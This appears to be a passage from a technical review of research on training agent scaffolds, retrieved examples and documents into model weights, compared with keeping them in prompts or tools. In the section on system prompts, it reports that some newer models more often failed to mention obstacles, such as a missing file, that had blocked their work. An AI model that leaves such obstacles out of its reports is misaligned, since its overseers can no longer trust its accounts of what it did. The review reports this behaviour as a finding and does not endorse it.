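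Ye and colleagues also conclude that starting from the student's own trajectory matters. The chemistry results don't establish this, because the reviewer wrote almost all of the text. The paper lacks a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol working alone under the plain scaffold, with the rewritten guidance in its context. If a student trained on those trajectories also scored 30%, the benefit would come from guidance in a usable form, and reviewing the student's responses would be unnecessary in this domain.

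The other two domains show how much ordinary training can achieve. The next table gives success rates in percent under the plain scaffold.

| Training data | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 |
| Student's own successful attempts | 31.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's trajectories | 20.0 | 32.1 | 12.0 |
| Review without guidance | 28.0 | 48.2 | 11.0 |
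| Review with guidance | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 |

On AppWorld, training the student on its own successes, without a specialised scaffold, produced about 70% of the gain from guided review. This method used twice as many attempts, but the trained model slightly outperformed the untrained model with the scaffold attached. The scaffold's guidance can therefore account for only part of the AppWorld improvement. The guidance was much more important for spreadsheets and chemistry, where training on the student's own successes produced almost no gain.

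Students trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's trajectories got stuck repeating the same command at least five times in 13% of spreadsheet tests and 21% of AppWorld tests, compared with 0% and 1% after guided review. This fits the argument for on-policy training described earlier.

*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when the specialised scaffold stayed attached. A Qwen model averaged 78.0% on seven business tasks. Its average fell to 63.1% after training that included a stronger model's complete trajectories, but rose to 79.7% after training in which the stronger model rewrote only the turn where each failed attempt went wrong. In one payroll task, the model trained on complete trajectories found the right answer but viewed its output 29 times and never submitted it. The 1.7-point gain from correction is close to the noise, so the evidence that correction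 avoids harm is stronger than the evidence that it adds skill.

Training can work without a reviewer. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on its own best travel-planning trajectories under an improved scaffold. The model's score on new tasks under the original scaffold rose from 0.323 to 0.454, about the same as the untrained model's 0.442 with the improved scaffold. Two differences may explain why this worked when the similar chemistry experiment failed. The training data included only high-scoring trajectories, and the original scaffold already had planning tools and several controls, so the model had less to translate from one scaffold to the other.

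### The need for a strong reviewer

To see how much the reviewer's ability matters, Ye and colleagues had each model review its own responses, with no training. Across three domains and two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average was 68.6% with the plain scaffold, only 69.2% with unguided review, 78.1% with the specialised scaffold and 81.1% with guided review.

The advantage disappeared with weaker models. On the chemistry tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 48% with the specialised scaffold but 36% with guided review. It replaced 66% of the responses it reviewed, and its unguided reviews lowered the score from 16% to 12%. Qwen3.5-9B is even smaller and probably couldn't have reviewed its own training data, so the main results depend on a much stronger model. Review also made chemistry attempts take about 2.4 times as long, although this slowdown ends once the training data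 is complete.

Software can catch some of the mistakes that even a strong reviewer makes. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026), which trains a small model to use its scaffold better, checks a teacher's preferred actions against the scaffold's records. For instance, if an action needs an object that the agent isn't holding, the software drops that example from part of the training.

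### Which behaviours transferred

Ye and colleagues also checked which individual behaviours the distilled model had learned, since a higher score doesn't show this. They turned the rules in each specialised scaffold into automatic detectors. For each rule, they selected the test tasks on which the untrained model showed the behaviour with the specialised scaffold but not with the plain one. They kept the 28 rules with at least ten such tasks. A rule's recovery rate is the share of its selected tasks on which the distilled model showed the behaviour with the plain scaffold.

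| Domain | Behaviour | Tasks on which it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Reload the saved workbook | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| | Protect cells that already hold examples | 24 of 26 (92%) |
| | Run the final script before finishing | 52 of 75 (69%) |
| AppWorld | Avoid repeating a failed call | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| | Check that a change took effect | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| | Retrieve every page of results | 21 of 53 (40%) |
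| Chemistry | Check structures with software | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| | List at least three candidate answers | 59 of 88 (67%) |

The average over all 28 was 82.3%, and retrieving every page had the lowest rate. AppWorld's apps return long lists in pages, and an agent that reads only the first page may miss the item it needs. The specialised scaffold included a helper that collects all the pages, whereas the distilled model has to write the loop itself. The reviewer also changed few responses on AppWorld, so the distilled model may have been trained on fewer demonstrations.

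These rates probably overstate the effect of training. The untrained model scores 0% because the team chose tasks on which it hadn't shown the behaviour in one run. If it reloaded a saved workbook 30% of the time at random, a second run on those tasks would show a 30% "recovery" without any training. Running the untrained model again on the same tasks would provide the right baseline.

Recovery is also a poor guide to success on the task. The average recovery rate was 90% in chemistry, 85% on spreadsheets and 59% on AppWorld. Yet the distilled model trailed the attached scaffold only in chemistry, and its lead was largest on AppWorld. A detector records that the model ran a check, even if the answer it checked was wrong.

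### What stayed in the scaffold

The chemistry scaffold contains knowledge as well as habits. One of its tools uses a library of standard reactions to propose starting molecules, and others check the candidates. The student learned the checking well, because it can call the same chemistry software, RDKit, from the shell. But to propose candidates, it must recall the reactions or write code to generate the molecules, and checking can't help if the right candidate is never on its list.

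This probably explains much of the gap between 30% and 38%. Ye and colleagues suggest that closing it may require more chemistry in earlier training or more distillation examples. A developer could also keep the reaction library as a tool and train only the procedure for using it into the weights. The distilled model may use far fewer tokens in chemistry partly because it no longer does some of the work.

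Context management is harder to transfer because it happens outside the student's responses. AppWorld's specialised scaffold, for example, shortens long tool outputs before they enter the model's context. A student can learn to request less text or save results to a file, but it can't make the surrounding software remove text or keep an old page. None of the 28 behaviours tests context management, so the 82.3% average doesn't measure how well it transfers.

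A web-browsing experiment by Tian and colleagues shows the limit more directly. Improving the scaffold raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on new tasks from 0.256 to 0.344. The biggest improvement during development came from keeping the two latest web pages in context instead of one. The team then trained the model on successful trajectories from the improved scaffold. With the original scaffold restored, the trained versions scored 0.216 and 0.231, no better than the untrained model. Training could not give the model the contents of a page that the original scaffold had removed.

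## Guidance that stays outside the weights

Harness-Zero's student kept many of its scaffolds' behaviors after training, but not the chemistry scaffold's reaction library or AppWorld's context management. Some developers leave the weights unchanged and improve what surrounds the model. This needs no training run and works even for models whose weights the developer can't access.

### A strong model writes the scaffold

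In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were four sets of questions about what people in a story believe or want. Each strong model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, worked inside a coding agent with 195 sample questions and their answers. It tested its scaffold on the sample, studied the errors and revised the code. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on a test set of 3,900 questions.

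GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% without a scaffold and 76.3% across 57 runs with one. Every one of those runs beat the unaided model. The best run scored 91.2%, close to the 93.9% reached with a human-designed scaffold and far above the 61.9% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without a scaffold.

Most of the improvement came from moving work into ordinary code. Suppose Ana puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and her brother moves them to a shelf. A program can predict where Ana will look just by checking whether the story says she saw the move. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The last column shows how many questions code answered without the model, averaged over the runs that recorded this number.

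| Question set | No scaffold | GPT-5.5's scaffolds | Human-designed scaffold | Answered by code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50.3 | 100.0 | 95 | 94 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 80.3 | 87 | 51 |
| MMToM-QA | 41.2 | 84.2 | 98 | 44 |
| MuMA-ToM | 46.9 | 85.7 | 96 | 36 |

Runs that answered more questions with code generally scored higher (correlation 0.72). In one run, which scored 87.9%, code answered nearly every question, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 had built a program for these particular tests. Such a program can be valuable to a company that regularly gets similar questions, but it doesn't make the weaker model more capable on other tasks.

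Part of the gain also came from simple fixes. Each MMToM-QA question has two options, so random guessing would score about 50%, but the unaided model scored 41.2%. It probably misread some questions or gave answers in the wrong format. Scaffolds with code to distinguish "most likely" from "least likely" scored 9 points higher on average than those without it.

Code can also fail badly. A single wrong rule could shift a score by tens of points, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by as much as 20 points. But a programmer can read and correct a wrong rule, and nobody can do that with a faulty behavior stored in the weights.

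Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger target, gained less, rising from 76.1% to 87.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from BigToM, and the model's score fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and question set. External guidance can interfere with what a model already does well, as can restoring a prompt that has been trained into the weights.

### Retrieving the teacher's examples

Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, lowered the cost of running agents without training either the teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, or the student, GPT-4.1-mini:

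1. Run the teacher on a few hundred tasks and store its trajectories.
2. At each step of a new task, find similar steps in the store and add them to the student's context, including the teacher's reasoning.
3. Have the student propose three actions.
4. Carry out the action if all three agree. Otherwise, let the teacher choose.

On AppWorld, different code can do the same thing, so another model call checks whether the proposals agree. The table gives success rates in percent and the cost per task relative to the teacher's.

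| System | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | AppWorld success | AppWorld cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 89 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Student | 18 | 31 | 28 | 9 |
| Student with examples | 87 | 43 | 55 | 15 |
| Student with examples and teacher fallback | 96 | 41 | 66 | 29 |

Collecting 500 ALFWorld demonstrations cost $29.50. Each later task cost $0.024 instead of $0.059, so the system paid for itself after 843 tasks.

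Fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini scored 94% on ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, solving about three fewer than the full system. The team also tried fine-tuning on AppWorld but failed, and one model solved no tasks even though its training loss had levelled off. Harness-Zero later succeeded on AppWorld with a much smaller model, so agent training can work there, but the earlier failure shows how easily it can go wrong.

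The student depends heavily on what the store contains. Without the fallback, it failed 53 AppWorld tasks that the teacher solved. An AI judge traced 33 of these failures to missing examples, such as when none of the retrieved steps demonstrated a needed operation. A developer can fill such a gap by adding one demonstration, which the student can use immediately. But the student always needs the store, and it must process the retrieved examples at every step.

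### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

A developer can also improve both the scaffold and the weights. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one agent improves another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full log of an attempt by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, then either rewrites that model's scaffold or trains a small add-on to its weights by reinforcement learning. On all three tasks, Claude started with the scaffold and switched to the weights when progress stalled.

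| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold, weights unchanged | Scaffold and trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges (accuracy, %) | 13.5 | 50.0 | 70.1 |
| GPU program (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Cleaning up gene data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that the scaffold shapes how a model searches, while training adds knowledge that no scaffold can supply. The gene-data task is a poor example of this, because the improvement after training came from two lines of code that round the results to whole, non-negative numbers. A scaffold could have included those lines, or a prompt could have specified them, although the scaffold search never found them.

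The legal result has a more serious problem. The model wrote classification programs, and according to the paper, the reward came from running them on the test cases. The 70.1% therefore measures performance on cases that had already guided the training. The model may also have learned to write better classifiers rather than learned the law.

The GPU result is the hardest to attribute to the scaffold, because the program became 12 times faster after training. Even for this result, the study has no run that trains the weights under the first scaffold, and none that uses the same amount of computation for more scaffold changes. The two kinds of update also optimise the same score, so each can end up exploiting the other's quirks. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the combination may break when either part changes.

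### Whether the gains carry over to another scaffold

*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026; first released as *What Does Multi-Harness RL Learn?*) tested whether training under several scaffolds gives a model skills that work under a new one. The researchers further trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attempts at coding tasks, collected under four scaffolds.

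Two versions of the training compared each attempt's score with different averages. The first used the average for attempts at the same task under the same scaffold, so the model learned nothing when those attempts all failed or all succeeded, which was the case for 55.1% of attempts. The second used the average across all four scaffolds, so every attempt contributed to training.

On SWE-bench Verified, the two versions raised the solve rate under the training scaffolds by 0.48 and 0.77 percentage points. Neither gave a significant improvement under a fifth scaffold. The best and worst training scaffolds differed by 7.13 points, so the choice of scaffold mattered about ten times as much as this training. The study didn't train a model under a single scaffold for comparison, so it can't show whether using a variety of scaffolds helped. The model also solved few tasks, and training on fresh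 attempts might have achieved more.

Small changes to a scaffold can also affect results. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found that, with the weights fixed, coding results changed when the scaffold shortened old tool outputs and intervened in stalled work.

Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, explain part of the problem by separating knowledge of a task from the ability to operate an interface. They trained Qwen3-4B to call functions in multi-turn conversations, using three formats. In one kind of training, which they call rehearsal, they told the model exactly which operations to perform, so it practised only the format. The table gives success rates in percent.

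| Training data | Native tool calls | JSON | Python calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 33.5 | 28.2 |
| Task solutions in JSON and Python | 8.5 | 47.4 | 52.5 |
| Rehearsal with native tool calls | 32.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Both of the above | 58.8 | 50.8 | 50.9 |
| Task solutions in all three formats | 59.0 | 49.5 | 49.1 |

Training the model on task solutions in the other formats made it much worse at native tool calls. Once it had also practised the native format, it did as well as a model that was also trained on native solutions. The solutions in other formats had therefore taught it something useful, but it couldn't apply this in native tool calls without that practice. The same pattern appeared on a set of reasoning puzzles, where the practice consisted only of copying out a supplied answer.

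Reinforcement learning under one scaffold caused no such collapse. On a medical-records benchmark, it raised the score under the training scaffold from 36.1% to 59.8% and left the other three scores level or higher. The comparison with fine-tuning isn't quite fair, because the fine-tuning loss covered every token in a trajectory, including the scaffold's own messages, while reinforcement learning covered only what the model wrote. Learning to predict one scaffold's messages may have made the model more dependent on it.

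*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training one model under many small scaffolds, because training under only one may tie the model's problem-solving to that scaffold's details. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that its training gains persisted when the model was moved to Claude Code and OpenClaw, but scores were lower than under the original scaffold. External instructions may also need changes for a new scaffold, but a developer can edit a tool's name in a prompt without retraining the model.

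### Documents as a test of content

The examples so far mix procedures with facts. Reference documents are mostly facts, so they test more clearly whether context distillation can store content. The usual way to use such documents while keeping them outside the weights is retrieval, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) used context distillation with forward KL to train documents into models. Each model wrote its own training questions about the documents.

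The team tested this on about 200 passages from each of four sources: Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. They also used HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from more than one passage. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-14B, with the four sources averaged.

| Method | Four sources | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no documents | 31.6 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 81.8 | 68.8 |
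| Distilled from documents | 87.7 | 73.4 |
| Untrained, with retrieval | 90.1 | 83.5 |
| Distilled, with retrieval | 91.4 | 87.0 |

Distillation recovered about 96% of retrieval's benefit on the simple questions and 75% on HotpotQA. The training questions covered one passage at a time, which may explain some of the difference. Combining distillation with retrieval worked best, so trained-in knowledge and the original text can complement each other.

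More training can close the gap on a small collection. When Kujanpää and colleagues generated 200 training questions for every test question instead of 30, a Llama model without documents averaged about 90% on the four sources, slightly above the 89% achieved with retrieval. But standard training for that model took 24 hours on one GPU for each source. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 38.3% to 34.0%. Mixing in ordinary instructions, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to them, kept that score at 37.2%.

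*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document and produce a small set of weight changes called a LoRA adapter. This training happens once, rather than for each document. After that, one pass over a new document produces an adapter, and the model can answer questions about the document without the text in its context.

*Doc-to-LoRA* reports near-perfect accuracy at finding a single fact hidden in texts more than four times as long as the model's context window, though this is much easier than learning a whole manual. With limited computation, the method also beat ordinary context distillation on realistic questions, while using much less memory and time. It only approximates context distillation, so a developer would still need to check exact figures and clauses against the source.

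The methods differ most when facts change. Suppose a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14:

- With retrieval, the shop replaces the policy file and the next answer can use the new figure.
- With ordinary distillation, the model keeps saying 30 until someone trains it again and checks that the old answer is gone.
- With Doc-to-LoRA, the shop can generate a new adapter quickly, but its software must stop loading the old one.

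Doc-to-LoRA saves space in the context but doesn't remove the need to manage documents, because each adapter is still a file that software has to store, choose and replace.

A procedure such as "check the current policy before quoting a refund period" remains correct after the policy changes, so it is a better candidate for the weights than a specific refund period such as 14. SkillCore similarly trains in general skills and keeps system-specific ones in files. Retrieval also lets a customer or auditor see the passage behind an answer, whereas a trained model can only restate what it learned.

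### Why trained models still have system prompts

Companies that train behaviour into their models still write prompts for them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI could reduce them in that product without retraining the models.

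Anthropic likewise trains Claude on its constitution but gives it a long system prompt in its consumer apps. Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The September revision added detailed rules against reproducing lyrics and drawing well-known characters. Willison suspects a link to a lawsuit by music publishers that had become public days earlier. The revision also asked for shorter answers and dropped a rule about ending abusive conversations.

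Some of these instructions might work well in the weights, but the current date, which is also in the prompt, can't be stored there because it changes. Anthropic puts the date near the end of the prompt, so the text before it can still be cached. According to Claude's answers to Willison, extra blocks of instructions also appear when a user turns on features such as web search or memory. That account comes from the model itself, but it would explain why Claude had rules that the published prompt doesn't contain.

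Anthropic has also changed prompts without changing the model's version number. It released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and revised its prompt the following January, and it updated the prompt for Opus 4 twice. Anyone can compare the published prompts line by line, which isn't possible with weights. To remove a single trained-in rule, a developer must retrain the model or return to an older copy, then test for side effects.

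Prompts also let customers share a model. One shop may allow refunds for 30 days and another for 14, and the same weights can serve both if each request includes the right policy. Separate adapters could do this too, but the provider would have to train, test and load one for every customer.

Permissions need stronger enforcement than prompts or training can provide. Developers can prompt an agent not to issue refunds above $100, and training can make it less likely to try, but it could still make a mistake or follow a malicious message. The payment software should reject larger refunds whatever the agent writes.

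### When training pays for itself

The cost of a prompt is easy to compare with the cost of training it in. Assume that:

- the prompt has 4,000 tokens and training removes all of them;
- input costs $1 per million tokens;
- training and testing cost $200;
- the trained model costs the same per token and performs equally well.

The prompt then costs 4,000 × $1/1,000,000 = $0.004 per call, so training pays for itself after

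$200 / $0.004 = 50,000 calls

If caching cuts the price of the prompt to a tenth, the saving falls to $0.0004 per call and the break-even point rises to 500,000 calls. A company that rewrites the prompt every month would need that many calls each month to break even, because each revision requires another $200 of training.

A small change in accuracy can outweigh the saving on tokens. Suppose the trained model makes one extra mistake in every 1,000 calls, and each mistake costs $1 to fix. That adds $0.001 per call, more than twice the saving with caching, so training never pays off. If it makes one fewer mistake instead, the total saving is $0.0014 per call, and training pays for itself after about 143,000 calls.
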